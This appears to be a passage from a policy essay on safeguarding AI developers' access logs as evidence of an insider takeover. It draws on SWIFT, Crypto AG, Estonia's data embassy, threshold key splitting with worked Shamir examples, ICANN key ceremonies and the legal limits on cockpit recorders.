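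After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began sending subpoenas to the Virginia centre for large quantities of these messages. SWIFT complied without telling the public, but it negotiated some limits. The Treasury could search the data only for links to terrorism, SWIFT's representatives could watch the searches and stop them, and an outside firm audited the arrangement. The New York Times revealed the programme in June 2006. The Treasury was able to get the data because SWIFT had put a copy in Virginia for safety.

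Belgium's privacy commission found that September that SWIFT had broken data protection law, though it cleared the company in 2008 after a longer investigation. By then SWIFT was building a new centre in Switzerland. From January 2010 it kept messages between European banks only in Switzerland and the Netherlands, where the Treasury's subpoenas to Virginia couldn't reach them.

The United States now needed the EU's agreement. The EU's governments signed a temporary deal in November 2009, but the European Parliament rejected it in February 2010. A revised agreement took effect that August. The Treasury must send a copy of each request to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks that the request concerns terrorism and is as narrow as possible. SWIFT then supplies the data in bulk. The Treasury can search the data only if it already has reason to link the subject to terrorism, and must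 delete unused data within five years. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the EU, can block searches.

At the first inspection, in November 2010, Europol's data protection supervisors found that the written requests were too vague to check against the agreement's conditions. Treasury officials had given Europol more detail in person, on condition that nobody took notes, and Europol had approved the requests. Anyone who approves access to the log of the eleven nights should refuse reasons that they can't write down and keep.

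In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the US National Security Agency had also been accessing SWIFT's data by other means. The European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the European Commission said it had found no evidence of a breach and left the agreement in place.

So moving the records didn't end American access, though it forced the United States to accept conditions that Europeans had a say in. The move also took more than three years from the disclosure, so a developer that waited for suspicion to arise before starting one would be too late. SWIFT also remained vulnerable to American pressure. In November 2018 it cut off several Iranian banks after the United States threatened it with sanctions, even though the EU opposed the American policy.

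### Crypto AG's hidden owners

Switzerland's reputation for neutrality also helped Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. They had it weaken many of its machines so they could read the customers' messages. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the full story in 2020.

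A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that the country's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company. Few of its employees knew. Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's salesmen, in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he did not know the machines were rigged.

An intelligence agency could secretly own a custodian, as the CIA did Crypto AG, which made cipher machines. Developers should find out who ultimately owns the custodian, and shouldn't let it supply the software that encrypts the log. If Crypto AG's customers had encrypted their messages with a sound system of their own before putting them through its machines, the CIA would have learned much less.

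### Estonia's embassy for data

A treaty can limit the host country's own power to search or seize records. Estonia keeps copies of essential state records, including its population and land registers, in a government data centre in Luxembourg. Under a 2017 agreement between the two countries, Luxembourg's officials can't enter the Estonian server room without permission, and its courts can't order anyone to search or seize the data. The arrangement is usually called a data embassy, and its protection resembles that of an embassy.

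The agreement protects records on the Estonian government's behalf, so it offers no protection against that government. If Estonia's prime minister had ordered the eleven nights, the prime minister's own officials could tell the data centre to delete the log. A treaty for access logs would have to give control to someone else, such as a court or a legislature, and require a long notice period before either country could withdraw.

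The treaty would also have to settle who may collect the log after a takeover. A similar question arose when Nicolás Maduro and Juan Guaidó both claimed to be Venezuela's president. Each named a board for the country's central bank, and both boards claimed about $1.9 billion of gold at the Bank of England. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that judges had to accept the British government's recognition of Guaidó as president. If the plotters took over the state and the host country recognised them as its government, they might be able to claim the evidence against themselves. The treaty could avoid this by naming a particular judge or international court that would keep its right to the log whatever government was in power.

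The table assumes that the suspect is a US president.

| Custodian | What Washington could do | What the host could do |
|---|---|---|
| American company with servers in Ireland | Order the company to produce the log | Seize the servers or order their contents produced |
| Swiss company with American customers | Threaten its business, subpoena it, or arrest staff who visit | Seize the servers or order their contents produced |
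| Swiss company with no American ties except the log | Ask Switzerland for help | Seize the servers or order their contents produced |
| Archive in Luxembourg under a treaty, controlled by a US court | Put pressure on the court, or withdraw from the treaty | Very little without breaking the treaty |

### What the host country gains

A foreign copy of the records helps most if the head of government is the suspect, or if the government and the company planned the takeover together. In both cases, the suspects control every domestic institution that has to obey the president, but they don't control a server in Zurich. A foreign copy helps less if a foreign intelligence service stole exec-07's credentials, because the thief might work for the country where the copy is kept.

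A host government that could read the log would learn what unreleased American models can do and which officials use them. If it found the plan for the interior ministry, it could warn the public, or it could say nothing and demand a trade concession from the new minister. Even a host that couldn't read the log could refuse to return it during an unrelated dispute.

Honest investigators might struggle to get the log back from a foreign custodian. The Justice Department says that requests for evidence under mutual legal assistance treaties can take many months. On the American side, these requests go through the department, which answers to the president. A special prosecutor or a committee of Congress would need a right to ask the custodian directly.

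### When the home government forbids the transfer

A dispute over testing new models suggests that the president could also stop the log from leaving the country. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026), citing Politico, reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the two companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. An administration official told Politico that the policy applied "because they're American companies".

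The Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request by 11 October (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The dispute concerned models rather than records of their use, but the White House's stated reason, that it wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, would also apply to a log containing an unreleased model's answers. A president who wanted to keep evidence in the United States could give that reason, and outsiders would struggle to show it was a pretext.

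The US government has issued orders as well as requests. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. Constantin reported that it restored access only after weeks of negotiations. A similar directive about access logs could immediately stop them from being deposited abroad, and bar a custodian's foreign staff from reading them even inside the United States.

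Encryption may avoid part of this problem. Under US export rules, sending unclassified technical data abroad generally doesn't count as an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to an approved standard and doesn't deliberately store it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. A developer could probably send an encrypted log to Switzerland without a licence. But the administration could change those rules, so Congress would do better to require the foreign deposit by law. Logs of classified use would have to stay on government-approved systems.

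Sending the key abroad with the records could turn the deposit into an export, and would let the host read everything. The developer shouldn't keep the only key either, since an executive could destroy it and make the Swiss copy useless. The remaining option is to divide the key among several holders, perhaps in different countries.

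## How would splitting the key among several parties work, and where does it fail?

Suppose five institutions each hold one share of the key to a developer's access log, and any three of them can open it together (a 3-of-5 threshold). A court, an auditor and an archive abroad could then read the log without the developer's help, but a thief who stole one share would learn nothing from it.

The holders must create a pair of keys before the first night. The public key can only encrypt, so the developer can safely have it. The private key decrypts, and it exists only as the five shares. When exec-07 asks who may sign in the minister's absence, the logging software generates a random key for that one entry, encrypts the entry with it, and then encrypts that key with the public key. It immediately sends the encrypted entry and key to several stores under separate control. The software can add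 to this log for years without being able to read any of it back. A coded account name and the date must stay readable so that people can later tell which entries to open.

Some weeks later, the investigators get a court order that lists the account, the dates and the entry numbers, and send it to all five holders. Each holder checks that the order is genuine, ideally by calling the court on a number it already has. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) mentions a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Holders who are satisfied apply their shares to the listed entries, and once three have done so, the investigators can read those entries.

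### Shamir's method with small numbers

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their papers in a cabinet that any six of them can open, but no five can. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

Shamir's solution needs only one number per person. It works because two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola. For a threshold of three, the secret is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the curve. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, here 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17.

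Let the secret be 11. Whoever sets up the scheme picks two more numbers at random, say 4 and 3, and uses them to build the curve:

f(x) = 11 + 4x + 3x² (modulo 17)

For holder 2, f(2) = 11 + 8 + 12 = 31, which leaves a remainder of 14. The five shares are:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1 | 14 | 16 | 7 | 4 |

For any parabola, three times the height at 1, minus three times the height at 2, plus the height at 3, gives the height at 0. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can therefore recover the secret:

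3 × 1 − 3 × 14 + 16 = −23, and −23 + 34 = 11

Adding 34, which is twice 17, doesn't change the remainder. Other groups of three use different multipliers. For holders 1, 4 and 5, the multipliers are 13, 4 and 1. The sum is then 13 × 1 + 4 × 7 + 1 × 4 = 45, which again leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17.

Suppose holders 1 and 2 are corrupt and pool their shares. They know that the secret is 3 × 1 − 3 × 14 plus holder 3's share, which modulo 17 is holder 3's share plus 12. If that share is 5, the secret is 0, if it is 6, the secret is 1, and so on through all 17 possibilities, all equally likely. The two holders therefore know no more about the secret than they did before, and a faster computer wouldn't help them. A real key also has far too many possible values for anyone to try them all.

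The holders can also replace their shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new curve that still crosses the axis at 11. A thief who stole one share before the replacement and two after it can't combine them. But three holders who secretly kept their old shares could still open the log, so replacing the shares doesn't fully end a former holder's access.

### Opening one entry without rebuilding the key

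If three holders sent their shares to the investigators' computer, that computer could rebuild the private key and read every session by every insider, not just those from the eleven nights. Shamir imagined a company signing its cheques with a device that rebuilds the key, uses it and then destroys it. The holders of an access log would have to trust that the device had destroyed the key.

Threshold decryption avoids the problem because nobody rebuilds the key. Each holder uses their share privately and sends back only a result that works for one entry. The calculation below uses ElGamal encryption, a standard method, with the same secret and shares as before. The arithmetic is now modulo 103, and the public key is 23, the remainder when 8¹¹ is divided by 103.

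To lock the first-night question, the logging software picks a random number, say 3, and computes 8³ = 100 and 23³ = 13. It multiplies the entry's own key, say 5, by 13 to get 65. It then stores 100 and 65 with the encrypted entry and deletes the other numbers.

To open the entry, holders 1, 2 and 3 each raise 100 to the power of their own share.

| Holder | Calculation | Result sent to investigators |
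|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100¹ | 100 |
| 2 | 100¹⁴ | 61 |
| 3 | 100¹⁶ | 34 |

The investigators combine the results with the multipliers from before (3, −3 and 1), this time as powers:

100³ × 34 ÷ 61³ = 13 (modulo 103)

Dividing 65 by 13 gives 5, which unlocks the entry. Nobody has calculated the secret, 11. The next entry uses a different random number, so the 13 does not help open it.

A corrupt holder could send a wrong number, and the investigators would get gibberish without knowing which holder sent it. Holders should therefore attach a mathematical proof that they used their real share, which anyone can check without learning the share.

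The other weak point is the creation of the key, because anyone who creates it alone can keep a copy. The holders can avoid this by creating it together. Each draws a random curve and privately sends every other holder one point on it. Each then adds up the points it has, and the sums are shares of a key that nobody has ever seen. But this procedure is easy to get wrong. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) found that one of the few published descriptions of it for elections was insecure. The makers of Belenios, a voting system, had cited that description as the basis for their own procedure, which turned out not to have the flaw.

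### Choosing the threshold

A high threshold makes it harder to open the log wrongly and easier to lose access to it. The probabilities here are invented to illustrate this, since nobody has measured them. Suppose each of five holders has a 0.1 chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that three or more are corrupt, and could open the log without permission, is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

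Suppose also that each holder has a 0.05 chance of being unavailable, perhaps because of a lost share or a fire. If three or more are unavailable, at most two are left and nobody can open the log. The same formula, with 0.05 in place of 0.1, gives a chance of about 0.0012 that this happens.

Both results depend on the holders failing independently. If there is also a 2% chance that one authority can compel all five, the risk of wrongful opening rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086, or about 0.028. More than two thirds of that risk comes from the single authority.

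| Threshold | Wrongful opening, independent holders | Wrongful opening, with a 2% chance of common compulsion | Too few holders available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 11.8% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 14.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 22.6% |

The risk in the third column never falls below 2%, however high the threshold. Beyond a certain point, finding holders who answer to different authorities is better than requiring more holders to agree.

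Corrupt holders can also block an inquiry by refusing to help. In a scheme with threshold *t* of *n*, any *n* − *t* + 1 holders can do this, so a 3-of-5 scheme can be blocked by three. If corrupt holders refuse every request, each holder has a 0.145 chance of failing to respond, through corruption or accident. The chance that at least three fail is then about 0.024, twenty times the figure for accidents alone. A holder who wants to protect exec-07 could also stall without openly refusing, by repeatedly asking the court to clarify its order until the takeover was complete.

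If *b* holders are bad, the threshold must be at least *b* + 1 so that they can't open the log by themselves. There must also be enough other holders to meet the threshold without them. That requires at least 2*b* + 1 holders in total, so withstanding two bad holders takes at least five, and withstanding three takes at least seven.

Splitting the key does not protect the log from deletion. If someone wipes every stored copy, the five holders' shares are useless, even if all five holders are honest. A president who could never obtain three shares might still be able to have the log destroyed if all the copies were in buildings that federal agents could enter. The places where copies are stored therefore need to be as independent as the key holders. One surviving copy is enough to recover the log, and investigators can check it against the published hashes. Splitting the key also does not protect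 any readable copy that the developer keeps for its own engineers.

### Two escrow agents and one president

The US government proposed a split key in 1993. The Clipper chip, designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), would encrypt telephone calls but let officials with legal authority for a wiretap decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split in two. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department, would keep one part, and an office in the Treasury the other.

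This would have stopped a single dishonest clerk, but both agents were in the executive branch. A president who wanted the two parts would have needed to instruct only two cabinet secretaries. The agents were also supposed to release the parts when a law enforcement agency certified that it had legal authority, so they would not have examined the court order themselves.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the chip's key escrow. With each call, the chip sent a block of data that officials needed to use the escrowed key, and the receiving chip tested this block with a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try fake blocks, about 65,000 on average, until one passed. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but officials couldn't decrypt it with the escrowed key. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and the government had largely abandoned the chip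 by 1996.

A developer could cheat in a similar way by depositing random characters in place of exec-07's entries. Properly encrypted text also looks random, so the holders might not notice until they tried to open the entries. To check, they could have an auditor type test questions into the research interface, then open those entries to see whether the questions were there. An executive who knew which accounts the auditor used could still falsify entries from other accounts, so the holders would also need to open a few random real entries and show them to a sworn examiner.

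Officials later wanted similar access to encrypted phones and messages. In 2015 the NSA's director, Michael Rogers, suggested dividing the key so that no agency could use it alone. That July, fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze, published *Keys Under Doormats*, an influential critique of giving governments such access. The paper explained that modern messaging systems discard keys after use so that a later theft can't expose old conversations, and that keeping keys for the government would undo this protection. It also warned that an extra access route makes software more complex and so more likely to have flaws, and that whoever stored the keys would become a target for hackers.

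Their objections are weaker against an access log. Investigators need to read old sessions, so discarding the keys would defeat the log's purpose. The log also covers a small number of insiders, who can be told about it. Holders might have to open it only once in several years, whereas police would want to open phones every day. But the warnings about complexity and about creating targets for attackers still apply. Thieves who stole three shares and a copy of the log could read everything in it. The holders could limit the damage by creating a new key every few months and destroying the old shares when the law no longer required anyone to keep those entries.

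### When holders lose their shares

So far, carelessness has caused the best-documented failures of split keys. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body whose members study schemes like Shamir's, held its 2025 election on an online voting system called Helios. It gave each of three trustees part of the decryption key and required all three parts to decrypt the votes, so that no two trustees could secretly read them. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes the association as calling this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could count the votes, and the association annulled the election.

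The IACR held the vote again from 21 November to 20 December, according to DIGIT, this time requiring only two of the three key holders to decrypt the result. Heise's *WTF* notes that this slightly weakens the protection against collusion. With the invented figures in the table, moving from 3 of 3 to 2 of 3 would cut the risk of being locked out from 14.3% to 0.7% but raise the risk of wrongful opening from 0.1% to 2.8%. For the access log, a threshold of 3 of 5 keeps both risks low.

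The association could hold its vote again, but investigators couldn't recreate lost records of exec-07's eleven nights. In March 2026, the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt couldn't decrypt 2,048 electronic votes in a national referendum. It left them out of the count, and the voters didn't get to vote again. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reported that all the keys to the electronic ballot box had failed.

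In Basel-Stadt, decryption required two passwords, one held by the canton's administrators and the other by its electoral commission. The administrators lost access to theirs, which the canton blamed on a USB stick, according to the Canton of Neuchâtel's *Incident à Bâle-Ville* (2026), a review by officials from five other cantons. Prosecutors in Basel opened a criminal case.

According to the review, the five cantons save each of their own passwords on three USB sticks, which erase themselves after ten wrong PINs. On the day they create the passwords, they also decrypt a test ballot box to check that everything works. After the Basel failure, they decided to keep another copy of the administrators' password on an offline computer in a safe that no one can open alone. The extra copy makes a lockout less likely but gives a thief another place to find the password. The Canton of Graubünden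 lists both dangers in its risk register: one person might learn both passwords, or a missing password might make the votes unreadable.

Spare copies help much less if they are all on the same kind of device, because one fault can destroy them all. Election keys have to last only a few weeks, but the holders of the access log's key might need their shares ten years later, after staff have retired and the devices have become obsolete. The holders should use different equipment from one another and open a test entry together several times a year. If one share turned out to be missing, the other four holders could issue new shares while enough of the old ones remained.

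### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, has followed this kind of routine since 2010. The system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has forged the address it receives, and the chain of signatures begins with a single root key. ICANN uses this key at formal ceremonies with outside witnesses.

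The private key stays inside tamper-resistant devices that are never connected to a network. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that a device can destroy the key automatically if it detects tampering. ICANN keeps devices at two sites, each with seven "crypto officers" from outside the organisation. At least three of the seven must provide their credentials before anyone can use the key at that site. Seven other people hold shares for recovering the system after a disaster, and five of them must take part in a recovery, according to BTW Media's *dnssec key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*.

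IANA, the ICANN function that manages the root, lists these people by name in *Trusted Community Representatives*. It excludes anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, with the ICANN affiliate that carries out IANA's work, or with Verisign, which publishes the root records. The 14 current crypto officers come from 13 countries, and only one is from the United States. The seven recovery holders are two Americans and one person each from China, the Czech Republic, Denmark, New Zealand, and Trinidad and Tobago, so no government could assemble five of them by pressuring its own citizens.

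ICANN has also had practical trouble. In February 2020 it postponed a ceremony because the lock on a safe had failed. That April, when the pandemic prevented travel, some officers sent the keys to their deposit boxes to ICANN's staff and watched the ceremony by video. This kept the internet's signatures valid, but it gave the staff keys that were kept from them so that they couldn't act alone. Holders of an access log would need a better emergency plan, because a coup may well begin with an emergency.

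A more basic difference is that ICANN wants to use its key and show everyone that it does so properly, whereas a developer whose leaders are under suspicion may not want anyone to open the log. It is reasonable, then, that ICANN's crypto officers can stop it from using the root key but can't use the key without its devices, and that both sites are in the United States. The holders of a developer's key need their own equipment and their own access to the stored copies.

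Holders also have to think for themselves. Benaloh and colleagues report that election trustees rarely understand their responsibilities clearly, usually all run the same software, and often just push the buttons they are told to. Five such holders provide little more protection than one. If they all installed the same faulty update, it could leak every share at once. A holder of the access log should have a lawyer read each request, use software from a different supplier than the other holders, and know that it is allowed to refuse.

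### Telling the public that someone opened the log

If three holders opened the log improperly, the public might never find out. Courts have a similar problem with surveillance orders. A judge who orders a technology company to hand over a user's data often seals the order and forbids the company to mention it. Seals are supposed to be temporary, but Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, has pointed out that courts forget about many of them, so the orders stay secret indefinitely.

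Frankle and colleagues designed a system that would show the public these orders exist while keeping their contents secret. One of the designers, Daniel Weitzner, was also among the fifteen critics of government access in 2015. When a judge signs an order, the judge also posts a "commitment" to a public ledger that nobody can edit. A commitment works like the hash of an entry with a long random number added. It reveals nothing about the order, but the judge can't later substitute a different one. The judge also posts the date the seal expires, so anyone can ask for the order then and check it against the commitment.

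The police and the company post commitments to what they requested and supplied. They add zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a proof could show that the police requested the same email account that a judge had approved, without revealing the account. Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* had earlier proposed using such proofs for secret rulings on foreign intelligence surveillance.

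The system could also publish statistics. Each judge would divide a private figure, such as the number of orders issued to Google, into 12 shares and send one to each of 12 federal appeals courts. The courts' computers would jointly compute the national total, and each judge's figure would stay private unless all 12 were compromised. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, the appeals courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds.

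Holders of the access log could post a cryptographic commitment to each request and decision on the ledger, then publish yearly totals. The public would learn, say, that holders had opened 3,000 entries in two investigations, and could ask questions if the number jumped before an election. But there are only a few frontier developers, so exec-07 might infer from a new post that an inquiry had begun. Daily posts of a fixed size would hide when requests arrived, like the fixed-size deposits to a regulator.

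Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't make people record what they did. If the police and a company colluded, they could post nothing or post consistent lies. Three corrupt holders could also open the log secretly if they got a copy of it. The stores could make that harder by releasing encrypted entries only after a request had appeared on the ledger, because the conspirators would then also need help from someone at a store.

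### Who might hold the shares

ICANN's rule against insiders is a good starting point, so neither the developer nor an agency that takes orders from the country's president should hold a share. Shamir's paper describes a company that gives its president three shares, each vice-president two and every other executive one, so that the president alone can meet a threshold of three. That allocation would not suit the access log, because the company's president is the person who most needs to be checked.

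In the United States, the five holders could be a federal court, GAO, an auditor without government contracts, an officer chosen by the opposition party's leaders in Congress, and a court or archive abroad. A president might install a friendly head of GAO and frighten the auditor, but those two couldn't open the log or stop the other three from opening it. The foreign holder might have to follow its own government's orders, but it couldn't open the log without two of the American holders.

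Any three of these five should be enough, provided they have a valid order. Making the court's share compulsory would let one frightened or partisan judge stop every inquiry. Requiring a judge's order would create the same problem if only one judge could issue it, so the law should let investigators apply to more than one court.

A stricter rule would divide six holders into two groups, with three public bodies in one and three outsiders, such as an auditor, a university and a foreign archive, in the other. Opening the log would take two holders from each group. Shamir's method can do this by splitting the key into two parts, both needed to open the log, and then splitting each part into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it. The table uses the same invented probabilities as before, and assumes that the authority with a 2% chance of compelling holders could make them either open the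 log or refuse.

| Rule | Holders the authority can compel | Wrongful opening | Log can't be opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 5 | All five | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Any 3 of 5 | Two | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 2 of 3 public bodies and 2 of 3 outsiders | The three public bodies | 0.1% | 3.4% |

The stricter rule protects secrecy much better, but a president who controlled the public bodies could use it to block any inquiry. When a power grab is suspected, a blocked inquiry is worse than a leak, so requiring any 3 of the 5 holders is the better choice, as long as no single authority can command more than two of them.

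Logs of classified use would need a separate key, because the government would be very unlikely to let a foreign archive hold a share. Choosing the other holders would also be harder, since the executive branch can revoke the security clearances of an auditor or of GAO's staff. Federal judges and members of Congress don't need clearances, because their offices entitle them to see classified information when their work requires it. Two judges from different courts and three legislators, at most two of them from the president's party, could hold the five shares themselves.

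## What can cockpit recorders teach about limits on using the records?

Key holders can refuse an improper request only if they know what counts as one. For decades, the law has limited who may hear cockpit recordings and what they may do with them, which is partly why airline pilots accept being recorded. Employees of an AI developer could have similar objections to a full access log, since it would preserve their mistakes, their half-formed ideas and perhaps their complaints about their managers.

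According to guidance from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, the sole purpose of these limits is to keep safety information available. Pilots who expected every remark to come up at a disciplinary hearing would say less to each other, and investigators would learn less from the recording.

### Who has the recorder

Large airliners carry two recorders. One records conversation, radio calls and sounds such as alarms and engine noise. The other stores flight data, such as altitude, speed and heading. Both normally belong to the airline or whoever else owns the plane.

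After a crash, the airline must preserve the recordings until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, takes custody or releases them. It must also keep its internal documents and memoranda about the accident until the NTSB says otherwise, according to *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

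The NTSB takes the recorders to its headquarters in Washington. NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)* explains that a committee listens to the voice recording and writes a transcript. Its members usually come from the NTSB, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the airline, the makers of the plane and its engines, and the pilots' union. The union's presence would make it harder for the airline to blame the crew by quoting a remark out of context.

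This arrangement leaves the recorder with its owner until something has visibly gone wrong, which is tolerable because an airline can't hide a crash. The eleven nights left no such visible sign, so if the custodian waited for an accident before collecting the log, exec-07 would have weeks to get rid of it.

### From two hours to 25

Cockpit recordings can also be lost when a plane lands safely after a near miss, because most voice recorders keep only the last two hours of sound. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and descended to about 100 feet before climbing away. By the time the airline learned how serious the incident was, the recorder had erased the pilots' conversation.

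The NTSB listed 14 cases of overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and has since counted at least 14 more. In February 2026, the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) extended the minimum recording time to 25 hours for newly built aircraft. Congress has given airlines until May 2030 to refit the planes they already fly. A 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,200 more than the old kind.

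Thirty-seven commenters raised privacy objections to the FAA's proposal. Some pilots feared that investigators would hear earlier flights that had nothing to do with the incident. Others said that crews would censor themselves for fear of being misunderstood by their employers, and that this could cause accidents. The FAA replied that investigators' needs outweighed these concerns, and that it knew of no case in which it had misused a recording. It also said that it has no authority over what airlines do with recorders once they get them back.

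ALPA, the largest American pilots' union, complained that the law restrains the NTSB but doesn't stop airlines or others from disclosing recordings, according to the One Mile at a Time blog post *FAA Extends Cockpit Voice Recorder Rule To 25 Hours, Despite Pilot Pushback*. The two-hour loop had protected pilots by erasing almost everything they said. An access log kept for years would give employees no such protection, so they would depend much more on rules about its use, and those rules would have to bind their employer.

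### Voice recordings and flight data

Federal law (49 U.S.C. § 1114(c)) forbids the NTSB to publish any part of a cockpit voice or video recording. But the NTSB must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. Section 1114(d) sets similar rules for recorders in trains, ships and road vehicles.

Congress first limited publication of cockpit recordings in 1982 and rewrote the rule in 1990, after an embarrassing case involving Delta flight 1141. In 1988 the flight's crew joked about flight attendants' dating habits so that the recorder would have it "in case we crash". The plane crashed moments later because the crew hadn't set the wing flaps properly for takeoff, and the public later heard the joke.

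Under section 1154 of the same title of the U.S. Code, a party to a court case normally can't get a cockpit recording through discovery, the process by which each side demands evidence. A judge may allow it only after listening to the recording in private and finding that the available transcript isn't enough for a fair trial and that the recording is necessary. The judge must then restrict the recording to that case and to people who need it, and must seal it if it becomes evidence. The section doesn't mention search warrants or grand jury subpoenas, so it doesn't obviously bar prosecutors from using them to get a recording.

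The FAA, which licenses pilots, does not use the cockpit voice recording in any civil penalty or licence case, according to eCFR's *Flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders*. In 1983 the NTSB argued that extending this restriction to more kinds of aircraft would encourage owners to install recorders voluntarily, and the FAA later extended it for that reason.

Flight data has less protection after an accident, because a record of altitude reveals nothing private. But airlines also collect this data on ordinary flights to spot dangerous habits before anyone gets hurt. The FAA first proposed not to punish airlines or pilots based on this data, but to keep the right to order remedies. Airlines and pilots' associations said they wouldn't continue without fuller protection. In its *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the FAA agreed not to use data from an approved programme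 in any enforcement action, "except for criminal or deliberate acts". The airline keeps the data from individual flights and sends the FAA only combined statistics. The FAA can still punish violations that its inspectors discover in other ways.

| | Cockpit voice recording | Flight data |
|---|---|---|
| May the NTSB publish it? | No, only relevant parts of the transcript | Generally yes, after an accident |
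| Can a party to a lawsuit get it? | Only if a judge finds it necessary for a fair trial | Section 1154 doesn't restrict it |
| May the FAA use it to punish someone? | Not in civil penalty or licence cases | Not if it comes from an approved programme, except for criminal or deliberate acts |

An access log contains both kinds of record. Account names and times resemble flight data, and the questions and answers are closer to cockpit voice recordings. This is another reason to let reviewers see coded metadata while keeping the text sealed.

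Pilots can also report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power over their licences. The FAA promises not to use these reports for enforcement, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* excludes accidents and criminal offences. An AI developer's staff might likewise be more candid if the body that stored their records couldn't punish them.

### The balancing test

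Outside the United States, an official or judge usually weighs each request. The international rule is section 5.12 of Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation. As quoted by SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, it bars a country investigating an accident from releasing certain records for any other purpose, unless a designated authority finds that disclosure or use "outweighs the likely adverse domestic and international impact" on that investigation or future ones.

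ICAO tightened the rules in 2016. According to ICAO training slides, protection for voice recordings begins when the accident happens and continues after investigators publish the final report. Anyone who wants a record for a court case must first show that it's the only way to establish an important fact. The authority then considers, among other things, how the requester would use the record and whether it suggests gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent.

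EU Regulation 996/2010 similarly reserves cockpit voice recordings for safety investigations, but lets a court or other competent authority release them if the benefits outweigh the harm to present and future investigations. Engineers can also use flight data for maintenance and airworthiness work, and others can receive it if it no longer identifies anyone or is shared under secure procedures.

British courts applied the test to two crashes while Britain was still in the EU. In 2015 a Scottish judge ordered accident investigators to give Scotland's chief prosecutor the recorder from a helicopter that had crashed off Shetland, killing four people. The pilots' union had objected, but the judge thought the public interest in investigating the deaths was stronger.

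The other crash killed eleven people at the Shoreham Airshow in August 2015. The police asked the High Court for evidence that the accident investigators held. In 2016 the court let them have cockpit camera film but refused them the pilot's statements. The law had required the pilot to answer the investigators' questions, and the judges feared that witnesses in later inquiries would be less frank if the police could read their answers. A jury acquitted the pilot in 2019.

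The Shoreham distinction would also work well for an AI developer. The log of the eleven nights is like the film, because it existed before anyone began investigating. An engineer's answers in a later safety review are more like the pilot's statements. A court could give prosecutors the log and still protect what the engineer told the reviewers, which would help the reviewers get honest answers about who switched off the policy check.

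IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, says that recordings should "in no circumstances" serve any purpose other than accident or incident investigation. Its position is understandable, because under a balancing test pilots cannot be certain who will eventually hear the recordings. Many countries also do a poor job of keeping accident inquiries and prosecutions apart. SKYbrary put worldwide implementation of ICAO's requirements on this separation at about 42% as of October 2020.

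### How the public heard a sealed recording

In 2026, people got around the American ban on publishing cockpit recordings without stealing anything. A UPS cargo plane had crashed in Louisville in November 2025, killing 15 people, including its three pilots. NTSB investigators heard an unexplained ringing on the voice recording and tried to identify it with spectrograms, images that show how strong each frequency is from moment to moment. They published these images with other case documents.

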